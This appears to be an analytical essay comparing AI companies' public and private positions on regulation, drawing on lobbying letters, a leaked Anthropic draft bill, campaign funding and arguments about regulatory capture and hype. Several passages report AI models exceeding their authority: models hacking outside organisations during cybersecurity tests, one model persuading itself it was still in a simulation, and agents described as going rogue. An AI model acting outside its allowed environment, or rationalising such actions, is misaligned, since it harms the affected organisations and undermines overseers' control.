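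The paper is compatible with Altman's request for a licensing agency in May 2023, though the two seem to conflict. Altman told senators that he did not want licences for that year's models, and GPT-3 was older and weaker than those. A company can want strict rules for dangerous future models and light rules for its current products. Altman also made part of the European argument in public. In London that May, he said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the threat within days.

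The text the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default and gave their developers a shorter list of duties instead. That was roughly what OpenAI had wanted, but its paper may have made little difference, since Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on the developers of large models. Even so, senators who heard only OpenAI's testimony would have had a misleading impression of how the company behaves when a legislature writes duties for its products.

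### The closed Senate forums

Schumer's first forum, on 13 September 2023, brought Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Nadella and Huang together with more than 60 senators. Reporters could not attend. Schumer told them afterwards that he had asked everyone whether the government should play a part in regulating AI, and that all of them had raised their hands.

We can learn very little from the show of hands, because Altman could have raised his hand for a licensing agency and Zuckerberg for something much milder, and neither had to explain what he meant. Schumer also had a reason to publicise it, since he was trying to build support for legislation.

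The *Washington Post* learned of an exchange about Meta's open model Llama 2. Tristan Harris, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the industry, told the room that his group had got the model to explain how to make a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such information online. Less than two months earlier, Amodei had testified that some of the necessary steps were not on Google or in textbooks. The senators had to judge for themselves who was right about Llama 2, whereas outside biologists could have checked the claims if they had been made at a public hearing.

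Zuckerberg replied with the same defence of open models that Meta makes in public. What we know of the forums generally matches the executives' public positions, but the participants chose which parts to repeat. Hawley refused to attend, partly because he objected to the companies advising Congress in private.

### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

State bills allow a fuller comparison because the companies put their positions in letters that survive. Most of these letters were not really private, and Anthropic and OpenAI knew that journalists would read theirs. But a company writing about a bill has to address particular clauses, so its letter is a good test of its general calls for regulation.

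Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if they failed in these duties and a model contributed to a catastrophe.

Anthropic's letter of July 2024 offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. The company did not want California to penalise developers before any harm had occurred, and it opposed a new state agency for frontier models. Wiener narrowed the state's power to act before harm and dropped the agency. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. In a 2026 post on X, Amodei fairly summarised the letters, describing Anthropic as having been "ambivalent" about the bill and saying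 it had objected to how small a company the bill could cover.

The letters are less consistent with what Amodei told the US Senate in July 2023, when he wanted the government to prevent harm by keeping any model that failed its safety tests off the market. A year later, Anthropic asked California to rely mainly on penalties after harm had occurred. Amodei later explained that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. This is a good argument against a long list of technical requirements, but a weaker one against letting a state intervene early when a model is plainly dangerous.

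OpenAI opposed the bill outright. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should set the rules. Wiener answered that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill. Altman had always asked for a federal agency, so OpenAI could oppose a state law without contradicting him. This position became harder to defend in May 2025, when he rejected prior approval at the federal level too. According to *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he also told senators that he did not think NIST needed to set standards for AI, though it might help, and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

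Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047. Meta's letter was consistent with its public position, since a developer that lets anyone download and alter its models is most exposed to liability for what users do with them. Musk supported the bill, although his own company would have had to comply. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less of developers. The largest had to disclose their safety and security protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that it preferred federal rules but would not wait for them, and it contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates"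 of SB 1047.

OpenAI took no clear position on SB 53. A month before Anthropic endorsed it, Lehane had written to Newsom proposing that California treat companies as complying with state rules if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or the EU. Technology trade associations lobbied against the bill, which spared their members from opposing it in their own names. Newsom signed it that September, and Meta then called it a positive step.

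New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark said that Anthropic had no official position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and might burden smaller companies. Alex Bores, its Assembly sponsor, rejected this criticism because the bill applied only to companies that spent very large sums on training. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the text close to SB 53 and signed it in December. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass the RAISE Act, although the company had declined to support the stronger version.

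In all three cases the companies became friendlier as the duties became lighter. This could be because they were trying to avoid regulation, or because Amodei sincerely believed that governments should begin with transparency and add stronger rules as evidence accumulates. The letters can't show which, because either motive would have led to the same requests in 2024 and 2025. A better test came in 2026, when Amodei said publicly that the evidence now justified going further.

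### Altman's visits to the Capitol

In early June 2026, the day after Trump signed an order on advanced AI, Altman met House Speaker Mike Johnson, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries and other House Democrats, as well as Senators Schumer and Sanders. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that he was promoting OpenAI's blueprint for federal oversight, including mandatory review of models. Trump's order had asked companies only to share new models voluntarily with the government for 30 days before release. OpenAI also wanted Congress to build on existing state laws, including an Illinois law that Anthropic supported. OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism".

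Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that on 29 July, after two of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, Altman said he supported legislation to slow AI development. Fourteen months earlier, he had asked senators for regulation that would not slow the industry down. This change was at least public, so legislators could ask him about it.

Nobody has published a full account of what Altman told members in their offices, so it isn't possible to check his private statements against his public ones. Sanders wanted to pause AI development and Johnson wanted a partnership with the companies. Telling them very different stories would have been risky, because either man's staff could have repeated an embarrassing remark to a reporter. As in the two-audience model, a second listener can keep a speaker honest even without the press in the room. But Altman could still have emphasised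 danger to Sanders and competition with China to Johnson without saying anything false.

### The unpublished Senate bill

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar spent September 2026 negotiating an AI safety bill whose text they did not publish. Senate aides described the terms to Reuters, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised them. The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

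*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the draft by 10 September. Voters could not read the text, so the most detailed objections came from the people Senate staff had chosen to consult.

OpenAI wanted the senators to act. In a blog post that week, Lehane called for "meaningful action over policy perfection", and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that the company was lobbying Congress publicly and privately. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks. Its public and private messages therefore agreed at least that Congress should legislate soon. Lehane's position would also suit a company that liked the current draft and feared the next Congress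 would write a stricter one.

Anthropic was sceptical of the talks, as were Democrats and AI safety groups, who feared the bill would let the industry police itself. Someone following the dispute in September would probably have concluded that Anthropic wanted a tougher law than OpenAI did.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and the company confirmed that it was genuine. The draft is the best evidence we have of what a frontier developer requests in private, because it contains the legal wording that Anthropic wanted Congress to adopt.

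Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the models. If they found an imminent risk, they would have 72 hours to report it. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but no other department or official could suspend it.

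Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained the same proposals the company had been publicly advocating since June. The draft's general structure does match those proposals, and a judge can provide the protection against political favouritism that Amodei's June essay called for, but the details differ more.

The June essay proposed that private testers work for bodies the government authorises and inspects. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft bill set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Developers could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The fee rule would not prevent this, since a developer could hire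 a more lenient evaluator the next time.

Blocking a model would also be harder than the essay suggested. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, and the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce would already have had to prove a grave and imminent danger, so in practice the judge could hardly overlook that harm. But if Commerce has to win a lawsuit each time, it may act too late against a model that could leak or copy itself within days.

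The contrast is sharpest on state laws. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations had told Politico that the company hoped states would keep passing stronger AI safety laws and so raise the standard nationwide. But its draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reports, including the main provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which Anthropic had publicly supported. The draft would also have affected proposals such as a Massachusetts bill to require outside evaluations every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with other technology companies about that bill.

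Anthropic had always said it would prefer federal rules, so its support for some preemption was unsurprising. Its draft would have overridden much the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act, but Hashim found that it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. Commerce would have needed a new act of Congress to tighten the federal rules later.

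Hashim did credit the draft with some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on companies' security and on automated AI research. The draft's caution about government power also has a reasonable explanation. Over the summer, the administration had used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models after a hurried series of phone calls. A company with that experience might want a judge between itself and the president, however seriously it took the risks. This explains the court procedure well, but not why the draft would let evaluators certify themselves.

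*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite part of the draft after several days of criticism. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough". The leak therefore changed what Anthropic was asking for. If the draft had stayed confidential, a senator's staff might have adopted the wording without hearing from Bullock or Calvin.

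A few days later, unnamed sources told the news outlet Punchbowl that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing their bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. According to Newsquawk's summary of that report, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions. The first request would have made the bill stricter and the second weaker. Both fit the leaked draft. The claim that Anthropic held up the bill is less certain. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had already stalled in late September, and the anonymous sources may have preferred to blame a company.

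### Campaign money

Companies and their investors can also show legislators what they want by paying for election campaigns. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center, an election law nonprofit, counted over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and similar groups before the 2026 midterms. Its paper *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors.

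The industry's political funds took different sides on AI regulation. The largest, Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, with Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as its main backers. It wanted a single, light set of national rules, and it chose Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The same month the *New York Times* reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million through its own committees, mainly on state elections.

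Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, given Anthropic's gift, but the side that wanted lighter rules did have several times as much money.

OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while its president, Greg Brockman, was giving money to a fund that was trying to end the political career of Alex Bores, who wrote the bill. Brockman gave his own money, so the fund's views are not necessarily OpenAI's. A legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill would still have noticed what happened to Bores.

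Public First Action opposes overriding state laws unless Congress replaces them with stronger protections. Critics disputed whether Anthropic's own draft met that condition.

Some of the money is harder to trace to a company. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta. In 2025 the group spent at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The advertisements featured American manufacturers worried about China, so viewers could easily have missed that Meta had helped pay for them.

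### Questions the companies did not fully answer

On 10 August 2026 Casar and 21 other House Democrats wrote to Amodei after Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), asked 17 questions and requested the public release of the logs.

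Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September that the reply was insufficient. The company had not released the logs and, by his account, had not fully answered most of the questions. He was particularly concerned about the members' question of how often in the past year a model Anthropic used internally had acted outside its authorised container (the restricted environment meant to hold it), and whether the company had told anyone. Without that number, legislators could not know whether the three incidents were rare accidents or part of a pattern.

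Anthropic did reveal some unflattering facts that a company concerned only with its image would probably have left out. It acknowledged that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that it had begun reviewing its tests two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It also reported that one model, Mythos 5, had recognised that its action would be an attack if the environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

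There may also be good reasons to withhold logs, which could expose weaknesses at the organisations the models hacked. A count of incidents seems less likely to help an attacker. Anthropic could have given the number, or said that it did not know. By then OpenAI had published a full technical report on its own incident, and Casar asked Anthropic to commit to a comparable one.

Anthropic had no legal obligation to answer, because a letter from individual members of Congress is only a request. A committee can issue a subpoena, but Casar's party did not control the committees. In such cases, Congress depends on what the company is willing to share.

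Anthropic had also committed to an independent review of the incidents with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Casar asked the company to publish METR's findings in full and to give a date. OpenAI had delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and he asked whether Anthropic would delay comparable runs until METR had finished. An outside reviewer could check a company's account against logs the company will not publish, but legislators would benefit only if they could read the conclusions.

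### Public and private positions compared

The private column below includes letters and draft bills that later became public, because they make up most of the evidence. A match means the company asked officials for roughly what it had asked for in public.

| Company | Public position | Position put to officials | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022–23 | Licences for future models above a capability threshold | GPT-3 should not count as high-risk under EU law | Compatible, but the public request sounded much stricter |
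| OpenAI, September 2026 | Congress should pass a safety law soon | Supported the Senate talks | Match on acting soon; details unknown |
| Anthropic, 2023–24 | Models must pass tests before release | Asked California to rely mainly on penalties after harm | Mismatch |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Authorised testers, power to block releases, stronger state laws | Self-certified evaluators, blocking only through a court, many state laws overridden | Match in outline, mismatch in important details |
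| Google | Hassabis's standards body, voluntary at first | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024; its requests on the 2026 federal bills are unknown | Cannot be compared |
| Meta | Open models and few restrictions | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024 | Match, on thin evidence |
| Microsoft | Praised Hassabis's plan | Unknown | Cannot be compared |

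## Should legislators believe the companies?

Anthropic privately offered Congress a weaker bill than its public statements had suggested, and OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act while its president was funding a campaign against the law's author. Legislators have reason to distrust both companies. But a senator who distrusts Amodei still has to decide how seriously to take his warning. That depends on how much more likely Amodei would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not.

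### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that frontier AI is dangerous enough to need a binding law. A company leader then warns of catastrophe. The senator believes there was an 80 percent chance the leader would give this warning if the danger were real, and a 60 percent chance if it were not, because warnings also bring attention and influence.

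In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the leader would warn in 80 of those. The leader would also warn in 540 of the other 900. So 80 of the 620 warnings would be true, and hearing one should raise the senator's estimate of the chance of danger only from 10 percent to about 13 percent.

Now suppose that warning is expensive, so a leader would do it with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and only 0.1 if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, there would be 50 true warnings and 90 false ones, so a warning should raise the senator's estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 10 percent to about 36 percent. Some leaders would keep quiet about a real danger, but those who spoke would be much more believable.

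This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, and only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. The ratio is 1.33 for the cheap warning and 5 for the costly one. A second senator who started at 50 percent would move to 57 percent after the cheap warning and 83 percent after the costly one, so two reasonable people can hear the same testimony and still disagree. Three cheap warnings from independent speakers would take the first senator to about 21 percent. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are not independent, because they run similar businesses and read each other's essays, so the third warning adds less than the first.

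Nobody has measured these probabilities for any real executive, but they show what the companies' critics and defenders disagree about. People who accuse Amodei of seeking regulatory capture or of advertising think he would probably warn even if there were no danger. His defenders think a false warning would harm him too much. A leader can also be sincere and mistaken, so proof that Amodei means what he says would help a senator only if Amodei is also good at judging the risk.

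### Advice from someone with an interest

It can be a mistake for a senator to hear only from neutral experts. In a 1985 paper, the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled a decision maker who receives imperfect advice, and found that under some reasonable conditions it is rational to favour biased advisers, even if neutral advice costs no more. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and explained that biased advice can be useful because advisers who recommend something they would normally oppose probably know of a serious reason for it.

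Suppose Huang, who opposes mandatory testing, would ask Congress for it with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.03 if it were not. If he did ask, the senator who started with a 10 percent belief that the danger was real should raise it to about 53 percent.

It is harder to say whether Amodei's warnings are surprising in this way. Most companies do not tell people that their product might kill everyone, so he seems to be advising against his own interest. But if strict regulation would make Anthropic richer, a biased adviser would give the same warnings.

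Even then, a senator should not always ignore him. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's work with a model that shows how much bias a listener can tolerate. Suppose the value of leaving AI alone, compared with regulating it, is equally likely to be anything between −10 and +10. A senator who dislikes regulation adds 2 to that value. An adviser who knows the true value, but would gain 5 from regulation, recommends regulating whenever the value is below 5. From that recommendation, the senator can infer that the value is between −10 and 5, which averages −2.5. Adding 2 gives −0.5, so the senator should regulate.

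If the adviser would gain 7, the range runs from −10 to 7 and averages −1.5. Adding 2 gives 0.5, which is positive, so the senator should ignore the advice. In this example, the senator should follow the advice only if the adviser would gain less than 6. A senator who suspects Amodei of wanting regulation for profit therefore has to ask how much Amodei would gain from it.

### The capture argument

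Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the companies they regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The paper adds that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture doesn't require bribery. A regulator that needs Anthropic's engineers to explain how models work may come to see the subject as they do.

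David Sacks has repeatedly accused Amodei of pursuing capture. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, made the case at greater length in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Warnings of catastrophe lead governments to make rules.
2. These rules burden small companies and developers of open models more than they burden the largest companies.
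3. The leaders who give the warnings know this.
4. They therefore give the warnings to weaken their rivals.

So far, warnings have been a poor way to get rules. More than three years after Altman asked for a licensing agency, Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Sacks can answer that a leader who wants rules will issue warnings if he expects them to work, whether or not they do, and that California and New York did pass some rules. But frightening the government is also risky for the company that does it. In the summer of 2026, officials who were worried about cyberattacks restricted Anthropic's models before any other company's.

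Miller's best argument is that only rich companies can afford independent testing, and that a start-up with ten employees cannot staff a complicated compliance programme. He compares the situation to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* had a similar worry about certification, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and Washington contacts to get through it.

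Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. According to Kahn, Amodei pointed out that many of the regulations he has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. The ten-person start-up in Miller's example would have no duties under the thresholds Anthropic proposed to Congress.

This answer is weaker for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be about 4 percent of such a company's revenue, compared with 0.03 percent of Anthropic's, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026. Any start-up that wants to challenge Anthropic has to cross the threshold eventually, but it would first face the much larger cost of computing power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) put Anthropic's commitments to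 buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A rival that can raise even a small part of that can probably pay for an audit.

Large companies can also gain by setting the standard that everyone else has to meet. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, and note that California, New York and the European Union based their rules partly on these frameworks. Other companies therefore now have to do what Anthropic had already chosen to do. This gives Anthropic a head start, although it doesn't keep anyone out of the market.

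Open models are the hardest problem for Amodei's defence because exempting small companies doesn't solve it. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so such a model is less likely to pass a strict safety test, even if the rule treats all models alike. Small companies that build products on open models could lose a cheap supplier, and Miller expects they would have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic instead. Amodei told his critics that he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

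Whether a rule that burdens open models is unfair depends on whether the danger is real. If an open model could help someone make a pathogen, the rule is meant to stop its release; otherwise, the rule protects Anthropic from competition for no good reason. So people who cite the burden on open models as proof that the warnings are false are already assuming that the danger is not real.

Miller also objects to the export controls on chips that Amodei supports. Miller argues that the controls led Beijing to spend billions on its own chip industry, which now competes fiercely with American chipmakers. If he is right, the controls were bad policy, but that does not show that Anthropic gained from them.

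The leaders surely know that regulation could help their companies, but this does not prove that they warn for that reason. A company that sells fire doors profits from strict building codes, and may still be right about the danger of fire. Cases where the safest rule differs from the most profitable one would be better evidence. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was such a case, and the company proposed evaluators who could certify themselves. That is a reason for suspicion, but it differs from Sacks's accusation that Amodei wants rules so strict that rivals cannot comply. The draft suggests that Anthropic wanted rules it could easily meet itself. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if strict rules mainly hurt small companies.

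### The hype argument

Another accusation is that the warnings are advertisements, because talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful to investors, customers and talented staff.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while people were discussing extinction. The philosophers found no evidence that the discussion caused the growth. They thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the rush to build similar systems then made people more worried. Their argument does not rule out a smaller effect on particular investors.

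The warnings also predate the products. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote the remark about superhuman machine intelligence that Blumenthal quoted to him in 2023. Seven OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought their bosses did not take safety seriously enough, although personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei contributed. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a safety team before a product. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, told Canadian members of parliament that the claim that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because researchers had held these concerns for decades. In the same testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

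A sceptic can answer that a start-up needs to promote itself before it has a product. Fear of AI helped OpenAI explain why it should exist, and may have helped it recruit. Altman also talked much less about extinction once OpenAI had customers. This is a fair point about Altman, though he may have changed his mind as he learned how the technology behaved.

Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down the danger of AI, though they would have had reason to stress it if fear were good advertising. Nadella said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, or arriving fast. Huang told the *New Yorker* the same year that AI worked no differently from a microwave oven. Cade Metz reported in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, partly because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that Facebook's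 research could harm the world. These companies had profitable businesses besides AI and more to lose from regulation, so their choice doesn't prove that a start-up would do the same, but it does show that people with a great deal to gain from AI thought talk of catastrophe was bad for business.

Anthropic's share prospectus provides a more direct test, because its readers were deciding whether to invest. If warnings of danger attracted investors, Anthropic had reason to stress them there. The company did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Yet Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem. He concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger and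 trying to sound as normal as possible. Companies use cautious language in prospectuses, and most investors had already heard Amodei's views, but a company that thought fear sold shares would have stressed the danger more.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic also told investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". If the company is right, its warnings put it at some risk, which gives legislators some reason to believe them.

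### What the companies did

Legislators can learn more from a company's expensive act than from a speech, provided the company would have been less likely to do it if its leaders were not worried. The companies' most obvious act has been to keep building more powerful AI. Within about two weeks in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for international means of slowing AI development and filed confidentially to sell shares. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model up to that point. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* pointed out that calling for coordination costs nothing and argued that the companies' real commitments were to the share sales and new models.

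Building AI while warning about its dangers is weak evidence about what the leaders believe, even though it looks hypocritical. A leader who fears AI and thinks that rivals will build it anyway may decide to stay in the race and try to make it safer. Suppose that 90 percent of worried leaders would stay in the race, as would every leader who was not worried. A senator who thought there was a 50 percent chance that Amodei was sincere should then lower it only to 47 percent after seeing him race.

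That estimate would be too generous if most worried people would stop, as some do. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He said the companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). When people like Coxon leave, those who remain are more likely to think that racing is justified.

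Anthropic is also doing more than keeping up with its rivals. Mowshowitz read its prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this, and that it would not slow down unilaterally. In June, two of its senior staff had warned that the same process could leave humans without meaningful oversight.

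*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares on 19 November. The sale made the company richer, so it cannot count as a sacrifice. Delaying it until Congress had passed a law on model testing would have been a strong signal of sincerity, because the delay would have cost the company money and annoyed its investors. The founders kept control through a special class of shares, which should help them resist demands for quick profits but also means they cannot easily blame shareholders if Anthropic cuts corners.

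After its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Kahn reported in mid-August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it added new controls. Idle computers are expensive, and competitors did not have to wait. But OpenAI had just suffered a public failure, and might have paused to reassure customers and officials even if nobody there feared a catastrophe. The pause is good evidence that the company took the hacking seriously, but much weaker evidence that its leaders believe AI could cause human extinction.

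Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. The company was evidently willing to lose business over these two uses, but it had not refused all military work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists it with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers that dropped earlier bans on military applications. The dispute is better evidence that Anthropic has some principles than that its forecasts of catastrophe are right.

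### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was supposed to make its warnings costly to the company. The original 2023 version defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause its development and release. Williams and Freund argue that an actual pause would have credibly signaled that the company thought the risks were serious, and might have pushed governments to act.

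On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, but moved its stronger future measures into the industry recommendations. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding.

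Anthropic (2026) explained that it eased its safety restrictions because its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. An executive was blunter, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated.

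The old promise had always been weaker than it sounded, because a footnote to the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that many people nevertheless thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund criticised the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they thought it better to admit the limits of a promise than to retain one that the company would not follow. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many other observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

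Anthropic could have made this change while still believing in the danger, because a company that feared AI, but feared losing to less careful rivals even more, would have made the same choice. But the change shows that competition can lead a company to drop a voluntary promise, so legislators who want a developer to pause at some level of risk have to require it by law. Williams and Freund conclude that if Anthropic thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for strong regulation. Amodei's June essay did so, but the leaked draft bill in October largely did not.

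### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and many other critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories said that Anthropic was racing to be first with self-improving AI, although the company had warned that people might lose control of such systems or use them to gather too much power. They accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its interests. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed.

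The Center for AI Safety called the signatories a rare coalition in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that safety researchers had signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Nate Soares signed because he belongs to a group that thinks AI may kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, presumably had other reasons. Thomas Wolf also signed, and his company, Hugging Face, distributes the open models that strict rules might limit.

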